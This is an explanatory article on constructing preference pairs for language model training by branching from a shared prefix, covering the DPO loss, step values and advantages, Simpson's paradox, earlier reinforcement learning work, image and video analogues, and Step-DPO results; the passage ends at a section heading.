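# Building preference comparisons by branching from a shared prefix

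## Preference pairs, prefixes and rollouts

Branching from a shared prefix is a way of making training data for language models. Developers train many models on pairs of outputs, with one output in each pair labeled as better. Usually the model generates each output separately from the beginning, so the two differ in many ways, including method, wording, length and perhaps a single mistake in the middle. The label doesn't identify which of these differences made one output better. In a branched comparison, the model stops partway through an output and generates two or more alternatives from that point. The text before that point is identical, and the comparison covers only what follows. Much of the research concerns mathematics, where a solution has visible steps and a program can check the answer.

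### How a model learns from a pair

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. The text is now one token longer and the cycle repeats. Since the draws are random, the same prompt leads to different responses on different runs. A model seen this way, as a rule that gives probabilities to the next token, is a *policy*, written $\pi$. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a whole response as a product:

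$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. So training can make a response less likely only by lowering the probabilities of individual tokens, and by default it pushes down on all of them.

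A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two responses to it, the *chosen* one ($y_w$, for winner) and the *rejected* one ($y_l$, for loser). When people provide the labels, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an annotator usually sees two responses side by side and marks a preference on a scale, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers then commonly keep only which response won. "Chosen" therefore means better than the other response, and both may be wrong. Human labels are expensive (a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around half a million dollars), and annotators' habits affect the data, such as a taste for long answers or giving undue weight to how a response begins.

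Many teams have another language model judge the responses instead. The judge either picks the better response or scores each one, sometimes against a written list of criteria. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the list omits an important requirement, the score can mislead even when the judge's comments read well. For mathematics and code, a cheaper method is to have a program compare the final answer with a known one or run tests on the code. Any response that passes can then be paired, as the chosen response, with any that fails. This method requires a reference answer or a set of tests, and it checks only the end result.

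Lambert stresses that the responses should be *on-policy*, whatever the source of the label. Strictly, this means they are sampled from the current version of the model being trained, but practitioners use the term more loosely for data from the same family of models.

To turn wins into a training signal one needs an assumption about how often the better response wins. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of $y_1$ beating $y_2$ depends on the two scores:

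$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher wins about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so preference pairs only give information about the difference between scores.

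The older recipe fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then improves the policy against it by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both stages. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: a policy that earns high reward without straying far from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. A number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The problem has an exact solution:

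$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But solve the equation for the reward and $Z(x)$ appears as a separate term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so the term drops out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^{*}$, and write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. What remains is the DPO loss:

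$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, and $\theta$ for the parameters that training adjusts. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. At the start both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response's ratio grows relative to the rejected one's. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

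However, the loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies the textbook that the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls faster.

### One problem in four steps

Take a small problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 40 rolls loose, and packs the rest in bags of 4, which sell for 3 dollars a bag. How much do the bags bring in? The answer is 24 dollars. A model generates a solution in four lines and slips on the third:

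| Step | Text | Step value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | | 0.7 | |
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 − 40 = 32 rolls left | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 ÷ 4 = 9 bags | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 9 × 3 = 27 dollars | 0 | −0.1 |

A *step* is a unit of a response larger than a token, in this case one line. Real responses have no natural step boundaries, so researchers have to choose a rule for dividing them. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first splits the response at each blank line. Other groups merge neighbouring steps or split according to the model's confidence.

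The *prefix* at any moment is the prompt plus everything generated so far. Before the slip, the prefix is the baker's problem plus steps 1 and 2. If the model goes back to that place and generates again, the place is a *branch point*, the text after it is a *continuation*, and continuations from the same prefix are *siblings*. One sibling might begin with "32 ÷ 4 = 8 bags". Another might use the revenue per bagged roll, $0.75, which also works.

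A *rollout* is a continuation that runs to the end, so that a program can check its answer. Rollouts are used to estimate the *step value*, which is the chance of final success after a given step when a stated policy completes the response. For example, the estimate could be the fraction of ten rollouts from that point that are correct. The policy has to be stated because a stronger model would reach a correct answer from more bad positions than a weak one.

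The values in the table are invented but consistent. Suppose this policy always gets the first two lines right and then produces a correct third line 75% of the time. After a correct third line, it reaches 24 dollars 90% of the time. After the slip, it corrects the error and reaches 24 dollars 10% of the time. The value of the prefix before step 3 is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The *advantage* of a step is its value minus the value of the prefix before it, so a correct third line has an advantage of +0.2 and the slip has −0.6. Along the failed solution, the advantages add up to −0.7 as the value falls from 0.7 to zero, and step 3 accounts for −0.6 of that total.

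Steps 1 and 2 are correct but have an advantage of zero, because this policy would have gotten them right anyway. The multiplication in step 4 is also correct, but the step still leads to failure. A valid step does not necessarily improve the chance of a right answer. Process reward models score each step, whereas outcome reward models score the whole response. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues distinguishes process reward models that learn labels for step value from those that learn labels for logical correctness.

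### What goes wrong with whole responses

If the model answers the baker's problem again from scratch and gets 24 dollars, the program marks the new response as chosen and the old one as rejected. DPO training then pushes down the log-probability of the rejected response, which is a sum over all its tokens, including those in the correct steps "6 × 12 = 72 rolls" and "72 − 40 = 32 rolls left". If the two responses had started with exactly the same tokens, the contributions of those tokens to the loss would cancel. But separately generated responses rarely match word for word for long, so training ends up preferring one phrasing of a correct step to another for no reason.

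Failed responses often contain correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 incorrect responses from a training run. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. To test whether such openings were worth keeping, they sampled 32 full solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a hard American mathematics competition for schools. They cut the failed solutions off just before the first error and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. This produced at least one correct solution to eight problems that all 32 full attempts had failed to solve. Those problems received up to 1,024 continuations each, compared with 32 full attempts, so some of the eight might have been solved just by sampling more full solutions. Even so, these openings could lead to a correct answer,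 and training on whole responses would have made the model less likely to produce them.

The same problem appears in reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Liu and colleagues note that when a correct and an incorrect response share their first two steps, training encourages those steps in the correct response and discourages them in the incorrect one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) attributes the weakness of answer-level preferences to these long correct openings, and Peng and colleagues object that rejecting an entire response discards its valid early reasoning.

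The chosen response can also contain bad reasoning. Suppose it had read "6 trays, 4 rolls to a bag, 6 × 4 = 24 dollars." The reasoning is nonsense but the answer is right, so the program would pass it and the loss would raise the probability of every line. Such responses are common. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions from three models and used a fourth, Qwen3-32B, to look for unreliable reasoning. It flagged 20% to 40% of the responses with a correct final answer. When they trained one of the three models by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose but the flawed share of correct responses stayed at about 30%.

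The exact share depends on the judge, and Ding and colleagues found that many judging models object to trifles such as an unsimplified fraction. But penalizing the flagged responses during training clearly improved results on AIME 2024, though more slowly at first, so the judges must have flagged some real problems. Human readers find such responses too, and *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts them into six types. One is the "Miracle Step", where a model reaches a crucial result by a jump that annotators could not connect to the reasoning before it.

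Whole-response pairs still carry some signal. Over thousands of problems, correct divisions will appear more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and accidental differences in phrasing will partly average out. But the signal is diluted, so learning from it takes more data.

### Branching instead

A branched comparison keeps the prefix fixed and compares only what follows it. If we stop the baker's solution after step 2, sample several third lines, and estimate the value of each by rollouts, the correct division comes out near 0.9 and the slip near 0.1. The correct line becomes the chosen half of a pair and the slip the rejected half, with the problem and steps 1 and 2 as their common input. *GPO* (2025) writes such a pair as $[y_{0:i-1},\,y_i^{+}]$ and $[y_{0:i-1},\,y_i^{-}]$, where both next steps are sampled from the reference model and the one with the higher advantage is labeled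 $y_i^{+}$. The loss then applies only to the division, not to the earlier multiplication and subtraction.

Several choices remain, starting with where to branch. Branching after step 1 gives no pair because every second line comes out right, while nearly every sibling fails if the branch comes after the slip. Some methods branch just before the first wrong step, but they need a way to find it. Scores are also uncertain, since ten rollouts after the slip could easily include no successes or three. It is also unclear how much text to train on. Training on the third line alone isolates the decision, while a full continuation also includes step 4 and any flaws in it.

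Selecting which continuations to keep also affects the comparison. Peng and colleagues use the remainder of an existing response as the rejected side and a newly sampled continuation as the chosen side. They generate the new continuation with words such as "wait" and "however" almost completely blocked, and keep it only if it reaches the right answer. Both sides start from the same context, but they were sampled under different rules, and only the chosen side was filtered for correctness.

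## What a shared prefix holds constant

The two responses in an ordinary preference pair share a prompt, which is why the constant $Z(x)$ cancels in the DPO loss. Branching extends the shared part into the response, so more terms cancel in the same way.

### The prefix in the loss

Let $p$ be the opening that both responses share, and let $c_w$ and $c_l$ be the chosen and rejected continuations. The logarithm of the ratio $\rho$ is a sum over tokens, so it splits at the branch point:

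$$\log\rho(y_w)=\log\rho(p)+\log\rho(c_w\mid p)$$

$$\log\rho(y_l)=\log\rho(p)+\log\rho(c_l\mid p)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between these two lines, and $\log\rho(p)$ appears in both. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(c_w\mid p)-\beta\log\rho(c_l\mid p)\big)$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with the opening included in the prompt. *BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same loss to explain its method, which trains agents that answer questions by searching.

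Suppose that training so far has made the baker's first two lines less likely, with a log-ratio of −2. The correct third line has a log-ratio of +1 and the slip has −3. The chosen text scores −1 and the rejected text −5 if the opening is counted, or +1 and −3 if it isn't. The gap is 4 either way. Changing the opening's probability therefore doesn't affect the loss, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to that probability.

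Every token after the branch counts toward the update, including many that have little to do with the decision. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the gradient token by token for models that extract structured records from text, where the chosen and rejected outputs can differ in a single label inside a long record. The gradient terms for tokens before that label cancel. The brackets and field names after it are the same in both outputs, but they follow different text, so the model gives them different probabilities and their terms need not cancel. Only about 20% and 13% of the tokens in the paper's two datasets directly encoded the answer being scored, so much of the update can go to punctuation.

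*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) has a theorem about a similar case, in which two responses differ by one token in the middle. The theorem uses a simplified model with an adjustable probability distribution at each position. It assumes that, before the DPO step, the tokens following the difference are at least as probable after the chosen token as after the rejected one. To a first approximation, one step then leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged, makes the chosen token at the difference more likely, and makes the later tokens in the chosen response less likely.

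Cancellation guarantees only that the loss has no term for the probability of the shared prefix. Updates from the continuations can still change that probability, because a real network uses the same parameters at every position.

The cancellation also depends on the form of the loss. SimPO, a relative of DPO, divides each response's log-probability by its length. Suppose the opening has 100 tokens, the chosen response 150 in total, and the rejected one 200. The opening's log-probability is then divided by 150 in one term and by 200 in the other, so subtracting them leaves 1/600 of it. Training therefore makes the opening more likely merely because the chosen response is shorter, and would make it less likely if the chosen response were longer. Computing both log-probability and length from the branch point removes the problem.

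Some other losses add a separate reward for the likelihood of the chosen response, and no term for the rejected response cancels it. Fodeh and colleagues add such a reward to raise the probability of correct tokens that the model is unsure about, which plain DPO can't do for tokens before the two responses differ.

Reinforcement learning has no subtraction between two responses to cancel the shared prefix, so designers usually exclude it explicitly. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) masks the shared tokens in its loss term for branched rollouts, and *BRIAR* (2026) includes a short proof that its branched samples contribute nothing to the gradient on prefix tokens. Zhao and colleagues do train the prefix, but with a separate signal, the average result of its continuations.

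A shared prefix also saves computation. Standard DPO code runs the model over the prompt twice, once for each response. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) puts the prompt and both responses into one sequence and blocks the rejected response from attending to the chosen one. This leaves the log-probabilities unchanged, and training ran 1.1 to 1.5 times faster on six public datasets. Those experiments shared only the prompt. With a 300-token prefix and two 100-token continuations, the model processes 500 tokens instead of 800, an ideal speedup of 1.6 times.

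### Removing prefix quality from the comparison

Cancellation in the loss determines which tokens get trained. The more important question is whether the label is about the right thing. For a given prompt, write the result of a response as

$$R=V(p)+A(p,d)+\varepsilon$$

$R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $V(p)$, the quality of the prefix, is the current policy's chance of success from there. $A(p,d)$ is the advantage of the decision $d$ at the branch point, and $\varepsilon$ is the effect of everything after that decision, which averages zero over many rollouts. The equation holds by definition. For the baker's failed solution, it gives 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0. For a solution that gets the third line right and succeeds, it gives 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.

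Now subtract one response's result from another's. If the prefixes differ, the difference is

$$R_1-R_2=\big[V(p_1)-V(p_2)\big]+\big[A(p_1,d_1)-A(p_2,d_2)\big]+\big[\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2\big]$$

With a shared prefix, the first bracketed term is zero, so the average difference is the difference between two advantages. This connects branched pairs to training methods that weight each step by its advantage.

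The first bracket would be harmless noise if good and bad openings were equally likely to lead to each decision. Often they aren't. Suppose that solutions to some problem begin with either opening G or opening H, equally often, and that the next step is either A or B. From G, step A leads to success 80% of the time and B 70%. From H, the figures are 30% and 20%. The policy takes A in 20% of the G cases and 80% of the H cases. A thousand responses would come out like this:

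| Opening | Step | Responses | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| G | B | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| H | A | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| H | B | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Within each opening, A is better by 10 points, but B looks better by 20 points when the openings are pooled. A appears in 500 responses, of which 200 (40%) are correct, and B appears in another 500, of which 300 (60%) are correct. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Step A could be something like rechecking the arithmetic, which the policy does mostly when a solution is already going badly, so most of the responses that contain it fail.

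Preference pairs have the same error if each is made by drawing one correct and one incorrect response at random from the thousand. Among the pairs in which one response contains A and the other B, B is on the chosen side in 69%, so DPO would teach the policy to avoid A, the better step. If we instead branch after the opening, continue once with A and once with B, and keep the cases in which exactly one succeeds, A is on the chosen side in 63% of them, whether the opening was G or H.

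Real openings rarely repeat word for word, so one usually can't sort existing responses by opening and compare within each group, as one could with only two openings. The siblings have to be generated instead. The sampler's choice at the branch point depends only on the prefix and chance, so differences in earlier reasoning, including unmeasured ones, can't influence the next step in one sibling and not the other. This works like a randomized experiment at a single point in the solution, at least until someone selects which siblings to keep.

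The policy succeeds 72% of the time from G and only 28% from H. This 44-point gap is much larger than the 10-point gap between A and B, but pairs that branch after the opening carry no information about it. A policy trained only on those pairs would learn to prefer A but would still start with H half the time. To learn which opening is better, it needs pairs that branch at the prompt.

Single comparisons are also still unreliable with a shared prefix. In this example, differences between openings account for about 19% of the variance in results, and the choice between A and B accounts for less than 1%. The remaining 80% comes from chance after that choice, which branching doesn't reduce. Averaging over rollouts reduces it, but slowly. Measuring the 10-point difference from opening G with a standard error of 5 points would take about 150 rollouts of each step.

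### Earlier uses of the idea

Reinforcement learning researchers compared decisions from a common state well before anyone did so with language models. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues described a form of policy iteration (alternately evaluating and improving a policy) that uses only comparisons. The algorithm picks a state, tries the available actions from it, and follows the current policy after each one. It compares the resulting rollouts to get preferences between actions in that state, and a learned model generalizes these into a ranking of actions for any state. One test problem was a simulated cancer treatment, in which tumor size and drug toxicity are hard to put on one scale. Comparing two courses of treatment for the same simulated patient avoids some of that difficulty.

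*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses numerical rewards, but its "vine" procedure has the same branching structure. The procedure runs the policy to produce some trajectories, selects states along them, and tries several actions from each state, with a short rollout for each action. This gives lower-variance estimates of how the actions compare than separate trajectories do, but it requires many more calls to the simulator.

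The vine procedure can also reuse the same random numbers in all the rollouts from one state. Two simulated robots that take different actions then face the same random disturbances, which removes part of $\varepsilon$ as well. This would probably help less with text, because once two continuations differ by a few words, the same random number leads to unrelated tokens. The procedure also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. That requirement is an obstacle for a physical robot, but a language model working on a mathematics problem needs only the earlier text.

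Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, applied the comparisons to tree search, which explores a problem by growing a tree of possible moves. At each position already in the tree, their algorithm normally picks two moves, simulates play after each and records only which result was better. They tested it on the 8-puzzle, which involves sliding numbered tiles into order on a three-by-three grid. With well-tuned settings and more than about 1,000 simulated moves per decision, it typically solved the puzzle slightly more often than a standard search that used the numerical scores. With smaller budgets, the standard search did somewhat better.

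Comparisons from a common position lost little by discarding numerical values, at least in a small puzzle with a reasonable scoring rule. The main difficulty was the amount of computation, because trying two moves at every position makes the number of rollouts grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied how people compare short segments of behavior, such as a few seconds of driving, that can start in different places. Most earlier work had assumed that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the total reward within it. In the paper's example, one car drives fast toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the segment ends. Another starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. The scrape gives the second segment less reward, yet most people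 would presumably prefer the driving in it.

They proposed that people judge by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a segment $\tau$ is

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^{*}(\text{start})-\big[\text{reward in }\tau+V^{*}(\text{end})\big]$$

$V^{*}$ is the reward still obtainable from a state by acting optimally. The second car begins in a bad state and ends in a good one, so its regret is low. The regret model predicted volunteers' choices better than partial return did in a delivery game built for the study.

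If two segments begin in the same state, $V^{*}(\text{start})$ is the same for both and drops out of the comparison, just as $V(p)$ does above. The value of the end state remains, and it can still mislead someone who looks only at the reward within the segment. It also drops out if both segments run until the task ends, because no further reward is possible. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both conditions hold. A branched comparison with complete rollouts meets these conditions, because its branches share a prefix and run to the final answer.

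### Images and video

Some of the most direct evidence comes from image and video generation. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. The partly denoised picture serves as the prefix. For these models, DPO usually compares two finished images made from different noise and applies the preference label to every step that led to them.

Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, point out that this mixes up layout and detail. For the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", annotators may choose the image with the better arrangement of animals even though one of the cat's legs melts into the dog. Their method, SPO (originally named Step-aware Preference Optimization), takes one noisy image, produces four slightly cleaner versions, and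 uses a scoring model to pick the best and worst as a pair. Since all four come from the same noisy image, they have nearly the same layout, so the pair differs mainly in detail. One of the four, picked at random, becomes the starting point for the next step.

SPO raised the image generator SDXL's score on an automatic measure of visual appeal from 5.95 to 6.36, while Diffusion-DPO, a standard method that compares finished images, raised it to 6.02. Diffusion-DPO did better on GenEval, which tests whether an image matches the contents described in the prompt. It scored 59.6, compared with 55.2 for SPO and 53.4 for the original SDXL. Liang and colleagues attribute this to SPO's weakness at layout. This is the same problem as with openings G and H, since a model learns little about choosing a layout if the layout is fixed before the comparison.

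It is harder to tell how much of the gain in appeal comes from the common starting image, because SPO also differs from Diffusion-DPO in its training data and scoring model. Two of the group's own tests help separate these effects. Both used an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had an appeal score of 5.37 before training. Picking two siblings at random instead of the best and worst still gave 5.80, compared with 5.89 for the full method. But using an ordinary scoring model, trained only on finished images, to compare the siblings gave just 5.41. So the common starting image was of little use without a scoring model that could distinguish between noisy siblings.

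The same limit affects where one can branch. Liang and colleagues don't compare siblings in the noisiest quarter of the process, where their scoring model is unreliable. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a diffusion model as the judge, which allows comparisons much closer to pure noise, and reports that these early pairs matter a good deal. Siblings also need enough steps after the branch to diverge. With SDXL, they were too similar to rank after one step, so Liang and colleagues let each run for four steps before comparing them.

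In video generation, holding something constant across each pair corrected a known bias against motion. Video generators make clean slow clips more easily than clean fast ones. Annotators tend to choose an almost motionless clip over a lively one with distorted limbs, and training on such labels teaches the model to produce less motion. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 419 prompts about people in motion. The model's score for amount of motion fell from 84.9 before preference training to 72.6 after DPO on independently generated pairs.

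To fix this, they made both clips in a pair from one real video. They added different random noise to two copies of it and had the model clean up each copy. The broad movement survives the noise, so the two clips move alike and differ in local details. Unlike siblings, the clips don't start from an identical state, but their common source holds constant the attribute causing the bias. With the same prompts, the same loss and about the same number of pairs, the motion score after training was 80.0, which recovers roughly 60% of the drop. Since little besides the construction of the pairs changed, this is good evidence that the independent pairs caused much of the drop.

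However, visual quality and agreement with the prompt were somewhat lower than with independent pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the less varied data. Their full method makes up the difference by collecting a label for each second of video rather than one for the whole clip, which is possible because the two clips line up in time. In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip was preferred in at least one segment. A single label for the whole video would not have recorded this, just as a single label for a failed solution does not record which steps were correct.

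### What can still differ after the branch

A shared prefix controls only for what comes before the branch. Two continuations can still differ in length, style and later mistakes, all of which can affect which one wins. Suppose one continuation of the baker's problem does the division correctly but then writes 8 × 3 = 27, while the other gets the division wrong, notices and corrects it. The final check rejects the first continuation, even though its third line was better. Rollouts average out such accidents, but a pair built from two single continuations has no averaging to reduce their effect.

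Zhao and colleagues returned search agents to the point just before their final answer and sampled 32 continuations from there, with further searching allowed. The rate at which at least one of the 32 succeeded was 10% to 25% higher than the success rate of a single continuation. An identical history, with nearly all the research done, could therefore still lead to either success or failure.

They also found that when the branch comes near the end and the evidence looks incomplete, the continuations that succeed are often those that go on searching. Training on them can make responses longer by teaching the agent to keep searching after it has found what it needs. To counter this, they branch a correct but unusually long response just before its last search step. If a shorter continuation also gets the right answer, they remove the extra step from training.

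Style affects the result mainly when a person or a language model does the judging. A program that checks the final number scores a continuation the same whether or not it sounds confident. Even with such a program, the loss trains on the winner's phrasing along with its reasoning.

The first token at which two siblings differ may not be where their methods diverge, either. One might continue with "So" and the other with "Next", and the difference in method may come two lines later. Fodeh and colleagues avoid this by taking a correct record and swapping one label for another that the model often confuses with it. The rest of the text stays the same, so the rejected version has a single, known error. This works for records because the other fields can stay as they are, but in a calculation, changing the third line usually requires changing the fourth.

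The preference also depends on the policy that completes the response. One sibling in the baker's problem worked with the revenue per bagged roll, 32 × 0.75, instead of dividing by 4. A weak model might finish that calculation correctly 60% of the time, compared with 90% after the division, so rollouts would favor the division. A stronger model might finish both correctly nearly every time. Both methods are valid, and the preference between them reflects the weak model's trouble with decimals. That preference is useful for training the weak model, but it is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

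### Replies and whole conversations

In a conversation, the natural branch point is just before the model replies. Both replies in a pair follow the same earlier messages, so an easy or friendly user can't make one look better than the other. But a reply also affects the rest of the conversation, which an annotator normally doesn't see. A tutor who gives away the answer may look more helpful in that turn than one who asks a question, even if the student learns less by the end.

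In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that preferences between single replies are a poor guide when a conversation has a long-term goal, so they collect preferences between complete conversations instead. They built a test environment in which one model teaches a topic to another model that plays the student. In that environment, their multi-turn method outperformed the usual methods of learning from preferences.

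The argument depends on what annotators judge when they compare replies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) treats a whole reply as one action taken in response to the conversation so far. The older method, which uses a separate reward model, trains a chat model to maximize the learned score one reply at a time. If the score measures immediate reward, this method ignores everything that happens later in the conversation, and Knox and colleagues can find no justification for that. If annotators instead prefer the reply that is the better decision, including its consequences, the score measures advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is the right policy.

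On this reading, comparing single replies works well as long as annotators can foresee where a reply will lead. That seems reasonable to expect for a factual question, but much less so for a lesson or a negotiation. Comparing whole conversations doesn't require foresight, because annotators can read what followed each reply. But two complete conversations have no common history. They may differ in every turn on both sides, and a single label covers all the differences, so a tutor's good question in turn three gets the same credit as a careless remark in turn five.

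The two approaches can be combined. A developer can stop a conversation at one turn, sample two replies, let both versions run to the end, and have the judge compare the endings. Both versions then share the same history before the branch, and the judge sees the consequences of each reply. But someone has to play the user after the branch. A real person can't have the same conversation twice without remembering the first attempt, so in practice another model plays the user, and the result also depends on how that model behaves.

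## Branching at the first error

Most failed solutions to mathematics problems begin correctly, so a natural place to branch is just before the first mistake. This keeps the useful early steps and branches at a point where the policy has already erred once. Three groups built preference pairs this way in 2024, and many later papers extend or dispute their methods. The groups found the mistakes in different ways and trained on different amounts of text after the branch, and that amount had a surprisingly large effect.

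### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built their pairs in three stages. They first had a model solve problems with known answers, ending the prompt with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:" so that the model numbered its steps. They kept the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Next, a person or GPT-4 checked each of these solutions from the top until the first wrong step, which became the rejected text. Finally, the model generated several continuations from the correct steps before the error. Lai and colleagues kept continuations that reached the right answer and used only the first step of a continuation as the chosen text. A continuation can reach the right answer despite a bad first step, so they allow for a further check of the chosen steps by a person or GPT-4.

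The loss is the branched form of DPO, with each continuation cut to a single step.

The paper's example asks for the smallest positive $x$ for which $x+4609\equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$, meaning that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The model's first three steps correctly reduce this to finding a positive number equivalent to 2104 − 4609 = −2505. The pair covers step 4:

| | Step 4 | Final answer |
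|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Add 12 until the number is positive: −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30 | 6 |
| Chosen | Divide −2505 by 12 to get −208, remainder −9; then −9 + 12 = 3 | 3 |

The rejected step uses a valid method and is wrong only in its arithmetic. Since 12 × 210 is 2520, the sum should have been 15, which also leads to the right answer, 3. The chosen step uses a different method and is more than twice as long, so training on this pair favors correct arithmetic but also favors dividing over adding multiples of 12.

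Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 pairs and tested the trained models on MATH (5,000 competition-style problems) and GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems). In the table, "SFT" marks models that they had first trained on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the first two models have 7 billion.

| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
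|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL | 51.7 | 53.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 52.9 | 54.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 54.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B-SFT | 54.6 | 56.5 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |

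Every model improved on MATH, and among the SFT models the larger ones generally gained more. On GSM8K, several gains are close to zero. The 0.3 points for Qwen2-7B-SFT amount to four questions. The 72B models started with higher scores and still gained more, so a ceiling doesn't explain the small gains. Lai and colleagues suggest that large models have more unused ability after supervised training. The two 72B models also gained about 3 points on Odyssey-MATH, a harder set of competition problems. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, one of them rose from one correct answer to three and the other fell from five to four.

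Ordinary preference pairs might have produced these gains too, so Lai and colleagues trained the same two models on 5,000 examples with each method. On MATH, ordinary DPO raised Qwen2-7B-SFT from 54.8 to 55.0, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8. The 72B model went from 61.7 to 62.5 with DPO and to 64.1 with Step-DPO. Out of 5,000 problems, the 7B model solved 40 more with Step-DPO than with DPO, and the 72B model solved 80 more. The smaller difference could easily be chance, but the larger one is harder to dismiss. Doubling the data to 10,000 pairs added nothing for the 7B model and 0.6 points for the 72B model.

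Another test replaced the model's own chosen steps with corrections written by GPT-4. Accuracy on MATH was 55.1, against 55.8 with the model's own steps. Lai and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy giving GPT-4's wording a low probability, which is hard to raise through training. They expect the same problem with corrections written by people, though they tested only GPT-4's. The 0.7-point difference is also small and comes from a single comparison.

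### Finding the error with rollouts

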